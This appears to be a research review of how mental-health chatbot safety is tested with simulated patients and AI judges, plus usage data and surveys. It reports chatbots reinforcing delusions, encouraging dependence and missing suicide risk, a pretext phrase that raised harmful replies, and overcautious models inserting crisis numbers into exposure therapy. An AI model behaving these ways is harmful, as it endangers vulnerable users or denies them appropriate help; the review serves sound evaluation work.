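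*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test that used 810 conversations between simulated users and nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Most tests of this kind follow roughly the same steps.

Work starts with a profile. Three psychiatrists crossed five vulnerabilities with six intents to make 30 profiles. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which here means a strong fear of being abandoned. The intent is what the person wants from the chatbot:

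- agreement with a distorted belief
- reassurance that lets them avoid something they fear
- a relationship to depend on
- help in playing down their symptoms
- permission for, or help with, something risky
- admiration for an extreme state of mind

A language model then plays the person. SIM-VAIL used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving it one profile and telling it to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure. It could not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so any harm would come from how the chatbot handled a plausible conversation rather than an obviously forbidden request.

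The simulated user then exchanged messages with the chatbot under test for up to ten turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. It could stop sooner if it judged that it had provoked a failure. Each of the 30 profiles was tested three times with each of the nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

Another language model judges the transcripts against a written rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 scales. Thirteen of these were about mental health, such as playing along with a delusion or inviting dependence. The main scale, "concerning behavior", runs from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each turn separately to show when problems occurred.

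Finally, clinicians check the judge's scores. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate 375 single exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied or how the judge had scored them. The judge's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at r = 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, compared with 0.41 between two doctors.

### What SIM-VAIL brought out

The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. Depression and insecure attachment fell in between. Trials commonly exclude people with psychosis, so their results may not reflect how chatbots behave with one of the groups they handled worst. The chatbots also gave worse replies to users who wanted emotional dependence, help with a risky act, or admiration for an extreme state than to those who wanted reassurance.

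Weilnhammer and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which a reply that would be kind to most people reinforces whatever keeps the person ill. An example would be the man who believes his colleagues are poisoning him and takes sympathy as confirmation. As a control, the team simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents, and the chatbots scored significantly lower for concerning behaviour with them. This fits the explanation, but healthy adults' requests may also be milder, giving a chatbot fewer chances to go wrong.

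Concerning chatbot behaviour increased as conversations went on, and increased fastest in those involving mania and psychosis. Some of the increase came from the simulated user, whose task was to provoke a failure. To test this, the team went back to the point in about 500 conversations where the chatbot first wrote something seriously concerning. Rewriting the user's preceding message to be calmer improved the chatbot's reply. Replacing the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one also made its later replies less concerning, with a difference of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale still detectable over the next five turns. A single bad reply therefore seems to make further bad replies more likely, an effect that a test scoring only one reply would miss.

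Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also simulated the user, the team retested it with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's, but the others were tested only with the original user and judge, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind both Swedish social-anxiety coaches, was one of the models whose behavior depended heavily on the simulated user's profile. Good results with socially anxious adults would therefore be weak evidence of how the same model responds to someone with mania.

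Newer models have replaced all nine chatbots, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. Among the nine, newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok, but SIM-VAIL cannot show whether this trend has continued.

The scores also don't estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe them as a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot cover every kind of patient. Real users will find other kinds of failure, so the term is reasonable in that sense, but it is misleading about how often chatbots fail, because few real users are trying to make them fail.

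### Other tests and newer chatbots

Several teams have built similar tests for narrower groups or more recent models. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated VERA-MH, which covers only suicide risk. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared 125 configurations of 33 models, each a model with a particular system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and reasoning setting. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIRROR-Eval, which tests companion apps that offer a friend or partner to talk to. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated adolescents. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) covered psychosis, but it mainly studied the judge and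 used single messages instead of conversations.

| Test | Who was simulated | What people checked | Among the newest chatbots scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues: SIM-VAIL | 30 profiles, up to 10 turns | 27 doctors rated single exchanges; a psychiatrist on the team rated whole conversations | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 |
| Bentley and colleagues: VERA-MH | 10 adults, from no suicide risk to immediate risk, up to 20 turns | Six clinicians employed by the test's developer, Spring Health, rated the 90 conversations | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
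| Vowels and colleagues: K-Bench | 200 cases of suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk, up to 20 turns | Six clinicians, some still in training, rated 151 transcripts | GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 |
| Liao and colleagues: MIRROR-Eval | Six people in Singapore, either thinking about suicide or planning it, 20 turns | Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, not the judge's scores | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
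| Mock and colleagues: SAFE-Teen | Teenagers in 106 situations with 983 variants, up to 20 turns | Ten clinicians rated 30 conversations | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Reese and colleagues: psychosis judge study | 16 single messages adapted from published case descriptions | Two raters without clinical training | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 |

The most consistent weakness is that chatbots sound supportive but don't ask enough about the user's risk. On K-Bench, configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring risk (finding out how serious and immediate a danger is), with a low of 22.1. In VERA-MH, the judge marked half of the 90 conversations as potentially harmful because the chatbot never clarified whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. VERA-MH's chatbots are older than the leading configurations on K-Bench, which scored above 95 for clinical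 judgement and exploration combined.

Even recent models often fail to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, with and without a system prompt saying that the user was 13 to 17 and that safety came first. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without this prompt and 24.9% with it. A chatbot failed a criterion in a situation if it failed in any variant of that situation, so these are not rates per conversation. The prompt cut failures over emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%.

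Mock and colleagues created the 983 variants by copying a conversation at the point where the chatbot offered help or refused something, then continuing each copy with a different response from the teenager. Without the safety prompt, failures over substance misuse, mental-health diagnosis and medication rose by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. Failures over emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined outside help. Real users who push back in this way may well be the ones who most need the chatbot to set limits.

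Liao and colleagues, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, found the largest differences between products. They tested the companion apps Character.AI and Replika and four general-purpose chatbots through their public interfaces, whereas SIM-VAIL and K-Bench connected directly to the underlying models. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots, which ranged from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3. Even Claude Sonnet 5 did something the judge classed as harmful in 46.7% of conversations.

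On Character.AI, the team tested characters set up as a best friend, a bully and a therapist. The therapist had the highest share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours, at 92.5%. Recognising the risk did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok 4.3 recognised it in 85.0% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours. These differences are probably too large to be entirely artefacts of the judge, but nobody compared its scores with a clinician's, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

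### OpenAI's tests on hard cases

OpenAI reported its own test results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), using more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms. An automated evaluation found that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's desired behaviour in 92% of them, up from 27% for the previous version. On a similar set about suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%.

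These scores measure how well the model follows a policy that OpenAI wrote, on hard cases that OpenAI chose. The remaining 8% or 9% is therefore not the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. Clinicians also might not approve of 92% of the replies. When OpenAI asked mental-health experts whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Still, a rise from 27% to 92% suggests a large change in the model's behavior, even to someone who disagrees with the policy.

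OpenAI's MentalHealthBench followed in September 2026. According to Mock and colleagues, it has 1,215 test items, mostly about adults, with 21% about teenagers. Clinicians wrote its criteria. It has no simulated user to react to the chatbot. Instead, the chatbot adds one reply to a fixed conversation, and the test scores that reply. This makes chatbots easier to compare because they all respond to the same conversations, but it cannot show whether a chatbot's own earlier replies gradually lead it to respond badly, as happened in SIM-VAIL.

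### When a safe reply is bad therapy

A chatbot can do what a safety rubric rewards and still be a poor therapist. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients describe a traumatic memory and stay with the distress so that they learn they can bear it. A therapist who interrupts to soothe them can reinforce the avoidance the treatment is meant to end.

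The models interrupted often. Three of them included "you are safe" in between 34% and 42% of their replies, and some gave crisis numbers in the middle of the exercise. When one patient was recalling a hostage situation, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded with advice to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. All but the smallest model scored almost perfectly for acknowledging distress, but in moments classed as imminent risk, scores for therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for three of the four models.

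That steep fall is based on only six moments, which another model classified. At least one of them, the remembered hostage situation, involved no present danger, so the classifier may have made the same mistake as the chatbot. Agreement among the three automated judges on therapeutic appropriateness was also poor (0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Suhas BN and colleagues blame safety training, in which developers reward a model for cautious and reassuring replies. This is plausible, but the main comparison was between four finished models, not versions of one model with and without that training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presumably had plenty of safety training too, yet it inserted crisis resources in only two flagged cases, compared with 139 for Gemini, so the problem may be crude safety training more than safety training in general.

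VERA-MH lowers a chatbot's score for failing to offer crisis resources to someone at risk, while a test based on prolonged exposure therapy lowers it for offering them to someone who is only recalling a trauma. Both criteria can be right, but a developer who trains a model to do well on the first kind of test could make it worse at the second without noticing.

### Whether the simulated person talks like a patient

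Clinicians mostly find simulated users believable. In SIM-VAIL, the doctors rated 44% of the exchanges as reading like a real person and another 36% as broadly plausible. However, they saw one exchange at a time, and a character who is convincing in one message can seem odd over ten. The clinicians who read whole VERA-MH conversations were less impressed, rating the characters' way of communicating 3 out of 5 and citing repetition as the least realistic feature.

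The VERA-MH characters also didn't always behave as instructed. Bentley and colleagues had instructed some to be open about suicidal thoughts and others to be guarded, but clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. Ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and when they didn't, the character nearly always seemed less at risk than intended. Guarded people are the hardest to recognise as suicidal, so if the model playing one reveals too much, the chatbot faces an easier test than it would with a real person who hides such thoughts. Bentley and colleagues have since changed how the characters are generated to reduce the repetition.

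K-Bench is the only one of these tests whose developers compared their simulated users directly with real ones. Vowels and colleagues used 50 real users' conversations with a voice-based chatbot called Amanda. They converted short stretches of text into numbers that represent meaning and found that real and simulated users overlapped substantially. The original Amanda studies had not let anyone at risk continue, so all 50 conversations were free of risk and the team could compare them only with simulated users who were not at risk. The comparison therefore does not directly show whether the simulated suicidal users resemble suicidal people.

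No one from the simulated groups appears to have judged the results. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents checked their simulated teenagers. Clinicians know how patients talk in a consulting room, but the same people may write differently to a chatbot late at night.

Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) designed *SimAI* to give simulated people reasons for their behaviour. Most simulators give a model a description of a person and let it make up the rest. SimAI first turns the description into a psychological network, a diagram in which arrows connect events, thoughts, emotions, behaviour and bodily sensations. For example, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes them more anxious. If the listener earns their trust, this loop can weaken and the person says more.

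One model, the Observer, draws the network from a patient's profile. A second, the Actor, plays the patient, with some of the network's arrows marked as things the patient doesn't yet recognise or mention. The Observer then tries to redraw the network from the finished conversation. Training favours conversations from which the Observer can recover a network close to the original. The networks came from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which the team expanded into 3,096 profiles.

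Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each interviewed SimAI and three older simulators. They rated SimAI highest for authenticity, with an average of 4.60 out of 5, but gave it 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best older simulator. SimAI's more varied behaviour may explain the lower score. In a safety test that used long conversations with 42 simulated users, GPT-4o showed the most risk, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5.

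SimAI has an advantage for safety testing because a chatbot's reply can set off a chain of reactions. Reassurance, for example, can lead to more avoidance a few turns later. However, the training checks only whether the conversation fits the diagram, and Li and colleagues say they have not established that the diagram fits any real patient.

### Whether the judge scores as clinicians do

There is more evidence on this point than on realism, though the studies measured agreement in different ways.

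| Test | People with one another | Judge with people | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.49 | Correlation with an individual doctor |
| Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.81 | Agreement beyond chance, judge against majority view |
| Vowels and colleagues | 89.4% | 94.2% | Identical answers, judge against consensus |
| Mock and colleagues | Not given for replies alone | 0.66 | Agreement beyond chance on 58 applicable items |
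| Reese and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 | Agreement beyond chance, three judges against consensus |

In three of the five, the judge matched the majority view of the human raters more closely than the raters matched one another. This does not show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a majority view is steadier than one person's opinion, and almost any competent rater will match it more often than two individuals match each other. Bentley and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by treating the judge as one more member of the clinical panel. Agreement across the panel barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.76, so the judge's ratings were much like those of another clinician trained on the same rubric.

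SIM-VAIL's lower figures need a similar adjustment. Suppose each doctor's rating combines a view shared by all the doctors with random variation. If two doctors' ratings correlate at 0.41, even a judge that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate with a single doctor's ratings at only √0.41, or 0.64. The judge's actual correlation of 0.49 is about three-quarters of that maximum. On these assumptions, the judge tracks the shared view fairly well, but the doctors didn't agree closely with one another. Of the 27 doctors, 17 gave no specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the team who rated whole conversations agreed more closely with the judge, at 0.73 on a measure of absolute agreement, though he had also helped design the test.

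K-Bench's 94.2% looks like the strongest result, but it is hard to compare with the others because it isn't corrected for chance agreement. If nearly every chatbot passes an item, a judge that passes every chatbot will nearly always be right. Vowels and colleagues also used the same 151 transcripts to calibrate and validate the judge, which could have inflated the figure. When clinicians graded the severity of suicide risk, they gave identical answers only 65.7% of the time, and the judge matched their consensus 77.5% of the time.

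SAFE-Teen shows how much the choice of items affects measured agreement with clinicians. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the clinical majority on 91% of 612 items, but most of those items were about whether a criterion applied. The 0.66 in the table covers the much smaller set about the quality of a reply.

Judges are best at spotting things that are plainly present or missing. In the psychosis study, the best judge agreed perfectly with the human consensus on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help. On whether a reply had embellished the user's delusion, a panel of three judges reached an agreement of only 0.34. Embellishment may matter more for someone with psychosis, since a reply can recommend a doctor and still add detail to the delusion. VERA-MH's judges missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings in which clinicians saw a high potential for harm.

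Reese and colleagues' criteria for the judge are also open to dispute. They count it as unsafe for a chatbot to challenge a delusion or keep asking about it, yet they cite guidance that encourages clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs. These positions are compatible if a chatbot shouldn't attempt what a trained clinician can, but another expert might reasonably score the same reply differently. Chatbots score higher on K-Bench for asking questions about suicide, so a chatbot that asked more questions in general would do better on K-Bench but worse on Reese and colleagues' test.

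Two automated judges from different companies correlated at 0.91 on SIM-VAIL's main summary of risk, far more closely than doctors did with each other or with the judge. This agreement does not show that the judges are accurate, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that models tend to judge their own replies more leniently, which is a good reason to use several judges.

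### Whether a better score means less harm

None of these studies shows that people who use higher-scoring chatbots come to less harm. Bentley and colleagues say they don't yet know whether VERA-MH results carry over to real users' outcomes, and Vowels and colleagues measured no clinical outcomes. To find out, researchers would have to compare scores for several chatbots, or several versions of one, with what later happened to the people who used them.

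In the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, self-harm was more common among people offered an online skills course, though an automated judge would probably have approved the course. If the course discouraged some of them, a rubric about its content would not have caught this. Tests with simulated users could also miss it, because a simulated user has no history of disappointing treatment and faces no risk of self-harm after the conversation ends.

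Accurate test scores can still mislead about safety in everyday use. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is as difficult as those in a test. Chatbot A fails in 10% of difficult conversations and 1% of ordinary ones, while chatbot B fails in 20% and 0.5%. A does better on the test, but overall it fails in about 1.0% of conversations and B in about 0.5%. A could still be the safer choice if failures in difficult conversations are much more likely to end in a death. Choosing between them requires knowing how often each kind of conversation occurs and what failures in each kind lead to, and the test doesn't measure either. Studies of real use, such as one of 20,000 conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, can help estimate how often each kind occurs.

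Simulation is good at finding bad conduct early. A developer can run the test before release, compare two versions on the same cases, and fix a fault before any patient meets it. The test can show that a companion app helps a user plan a suicide without putting anyone at risk. Rare failures are also much easier to look for, because the rule of three then applies to conversations instead of participants, and Mock and colleagues ran more than 32,000 conversations. But those conversations are only as varied as the profiles behind them, and small samples are still weak evidence. SIM-VAIL ran each profile three times with each chatbot, and three conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

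A failed test is easier to act on than a passed one. If a chatbot tells a simulated user how to carry out a suicide plan, the developer has a reason to fix it even if the simulated user was unrealistic, because a real person could receive the same reply. A pass shows that the chatbot behaved well towards a language model playing a patient, but how real patients fare also depends on who they are, how much they use the chatbot and what other help they have.

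## Usage data and surveys on who turns to chatbots

Only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also the source of the test scores described earlier, estimated how many users show these signs in a given week. ChatGPT had just reached 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The Australian Psychological Society gave the first two rates in the table as numbers of people, and the same calculation gives the third.

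| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

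One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. ABC7 News misread OpenAI's score on its hard test cases when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

### Warning signs and excluded users

OpenAI's rates don't measure the share of users a trial would exclude. Ines, the hypothetical user with suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent, would not count towards the 0.15%, yet the trial of the body dysmorphic disorder app would have turned her away. The count of messages includes less explicit suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI gave no matching figure for people. Similarly, a man with schizophrenia who only asks ChatGPT for recipes would not count towards the 0.07%.

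A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people go through a crisis over a longer period. The total for a year is somewhere between 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting each account once over a year.

Together, the psychosis and suicide groups make up at most 0.22% of weekly users. Excluding so small a share would leave little doubt about a product's average effect, even under the worst-case calculation in the section on statistics. But most ChatGPT users are not looking for emotional support. Suppose that one in ten are, and that everyone who shows these signs is among them. The excluded share of people seeking support would then be up to 2.2%, which in the worst case is enough to cancel the 2-point benefit in that section's example.

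### Why the 2025 rates do not fit today's users

No company seems to have published a newer estimate. *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (STAT, April 2026) and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) both still used OpenAI's 2025 figures. Anthropic has instead published the share of conversations with Claude that are psychotherapy or counselling, about 0.34%, but most people who discuss their feelings are not in danger.

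In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) estimated 384,000 counselling conversations by multiplying Anthropic's 0.34% by the 113 million people they say visited Claude's web app in a month. The estimate is correct only if each person had exactly one conversation.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At the old rates, about 840,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Both estimates could be badly wrong. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that has become more global and diverse, so the newer users may differ from the first 800 million. It also reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. Someone who opens it every day has more chances to be counted in a given week than someone who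 opens it once, even if their health is the same.

OpenAI has also changed how it looks for risk. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, so ChatGPT can detect when a request that looks harmless on its own is dangerous. If OpenAI repeated its estimate with these notes, the estimated rate could rise without any change in users' health. The company warned in 2025 that its estimates might "change materially" and that later measurements might not be comparable.

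It is equally hard to tell whether the rates had been rising before October 2025. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times investigation, reports that at an earlier stage OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

### Why rare conversations are hard to count

When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote, explaining that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

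These numbers are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's system. Suppose a detector checks a million users, of whom 700 (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania. It flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and leaves either 99.9% or 99% of the other users unflagged (its specificity).

| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 630 | 630 |
| Real cases missed | 70 | 70 |
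| Other users flagged by mistake | 999 | 9,993 |
| Share of flagged users who are real cases | 39% | 6% |

Simply counting the flagged users would give a rate of 0.16% with the better detector and 1.06% with the worse one, when the true rate is 0.07%. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them, but a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot. For example, if the analyst assumed a specificity of 99.9% but it was actually 99.95%, the corrected estimate would be 0.07% when the true rate was about 0.13%.

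By the rule of three, a team would need to test about 3,000 people without the condition, and see no false alarms, to be confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. OpenAI did not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity with its estimates, or say whether it had corrected for false alarms, so the rates are best read as rough indications of scale.

False alarms also limit how a company can respond to the people it flags. With 800 million users and 99% specificity, the detector in the example would flag about 8.5 million people a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to read.

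### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for suicidal thoughts and self-harm in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six researchers work for the company, and the transcripts are not public.

Ash has two safeguards. The model that writes the replies should recognise risk and offer crisis resources, such as the US helpline 988. A separate classifier reads what users type and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects danger.

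The team drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. An automated judge evaluated each conversation four times. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four evaluations was enough to trigger this review. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the team required three flags.

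| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Neither safeguard offered crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

Stamatis and colleagues report that the safeguards failed in 3 of the 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. But the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of the 800, and excluding those raises the failure rate to 3 in 536, or 0.56%. This still assumes that all 456 conversations caught by the classifier involved real risk, which the psychologists did not check. On the same assumption, the classifier alone missed 80 of the 536, or 15%. The chatbot's replies acted as a second safeguard, offering crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

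To look for cases the judge might have missed, psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1.0%), though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.2%. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The team correctly concludes that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed risk, but most conversations contain no risk. Among those that do, the failure rate could still be as high as 39%, because the sample included only six.

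A detector's precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. In the same sample, the judge flagged 11 of the 600 conversations, and 6 of those 11 (55%) were real cases. If the judge had the same error rates in a population where only 0.07% of conversations were real cases, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

All three failures involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves, and who later wrote that the urge had passed. Ash had given that user crisis resources a week earlier. The audit's measure therefore counts a conversation that may have helped as a failure and would count a cold reply with a helpline number as a success.

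Real users also write in ways that a test might not include. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user wrote only in this code, the classifier did not trigger, but the model decoded the messages and offered crisis resources.

The team also ran Ash through four published test sets, without its classifier or other product safeguards. Two were too easy to be informative because nearly every model passed. On prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time. When the tester added "This is for a presentation", the rate rose to 10%. These rates can't be compared directly with the audit's, because the tests measured harmful content and the audit measured missing crisis resources. The increase shows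 that Ash's failure rate depends heavily on how people phrase their requests.

One test suggests Ash may sometimes be too cautious. Asked for the best online resources for someone who has had suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25% of attempts, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that fewer direct answers could mean either good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

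The audit covered only suicide and self-harm, so it provides no evidence about delusions or mania. Users who agreed to share their conversations may also trust Ash more, or be less distressed, than those who refused.

### How many people use chatbots for support

Surveys can cover users of any chatbot, but their results depend heavily on who is asked. Shah and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote a widely cited survey, report that it found 48.7% of language-model users with a mental-health condition had used the models for support or therapy-related goals. According to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, the survey covered a non-random online sample of 499 US adults who reported having a condition.

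Later writers often omit that these people already used language models. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, for example, gives a rate of about 49% "among those with existing mental health challenges". If only half of all people with a condition used language models, about 24% of the whole group would use them for support.

Other estimates vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* compares two samples of about 1,800 US adults in which 24% and 35% had used language models for mental health. The figure was 38% in a Dutch study of 771 adults with a past or present condition, and a review of earlier surveys found results from 3% to 70%. The 35% figure comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, which surveyed 1,805 people from a commercial online panel in October 2025. It asked people aged 18 to 49 about use at least once a week. The 24%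 figure might count people who had tried it once, so the two results may not be comparable. About 5.5% of the panel were heavy users who regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with AI.

The evidence on young people in the United States is somewhat better, because one survey weighted its answers to represent the national population. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 19.2% of adolescents and young adults, or about 8.2 million people, had ever asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. Among those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months, the figure was 27.7%. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody that they used it, so doctors will often not know unless they ask.

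NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most tweens and teenagers say they turn to chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework. OpenAI's own data put teenagers' average use of ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% using it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average reveals little about the children most at risk, because it would barely change if the small group of heavy users became much more unwell.

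### Patients and people with suicidal thoughts

In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of online volunteers by asking every new adult patient at a German psychotherapy clinic about chatbot use over six months. Of 1,048 patients with a diagnosis, 812 answered the main question, and 245 of them (30.1%) had used a chatbot for mental health. Users were younger than non-users (average age 35 versus 44), and women's odds of use were about twice men's.

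The team predicted from age, sex and diagnosis that 29.5% of the patients who did not answer had also used a chatbot. This estimate is reliable only if patients who skipped the question used chatbots about as often as those of the same age, sex and diagnosis who answered it. Patients embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to skip it.

Among the 197 users who answered a question about personal crises, 121 (61.4%) had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those 121 said it had not helped. The patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, so the crises were not necessarily suicidal. The clinic mostly treats depression, anxiety, trauma, eating disorders and physical symptoms linked to distress, and Diel and colleagues did not report separate results for psychosis.

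Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had a recent mental-health problem, so the survey can't show how common such use is. But it included people whom trials often exclude. In the year before the survey, 51.5% had suicidal thoughts, including passive ones, and 10.4% stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

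Participants with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more harm and more reliance on AI. Overall, 54% had seen a chatbot encourage or normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce a belief with no basis in reality. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 19 of 21 among those who had been in hospital. It did not rise with how often people used chatbots for support.

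A trial that excluded people with suicidal thoughts could therefore measure the benefits fairly well while underestimating the harms. However, the survey relies on people's own accounts and can't include anyone who has died. Someone with a delusion is unlikely to report that a chatbot reinforced it, because they don't think the belief is false. People who are more unwell may also raise riskier subjects, or remember bad replies more clearly.

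Participants ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Those without suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or a human to replies that continued the conversation. This preference was almost absent among participants with two or more markers of risk. Testing a crisis message on people at low risk could therefore mislead researchers about how people at high risk will react.

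### Why heavy use and poor health go together

Surveys suggest some reasons why a chatbot's heaviest users may already be unwell. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 40.1% of participants had nobody they trusted to talk to. About three in ten could not afford professional support, and a similar share could not get it soon enough. More than half often turned to AI to get through moments of intense distress, so people probably use it more when they feel worse. Loneliness, lack of care and worsening symptoms can therefore all lead to heavy use, and each can make someone more unwell even if the chatbot has no effect.

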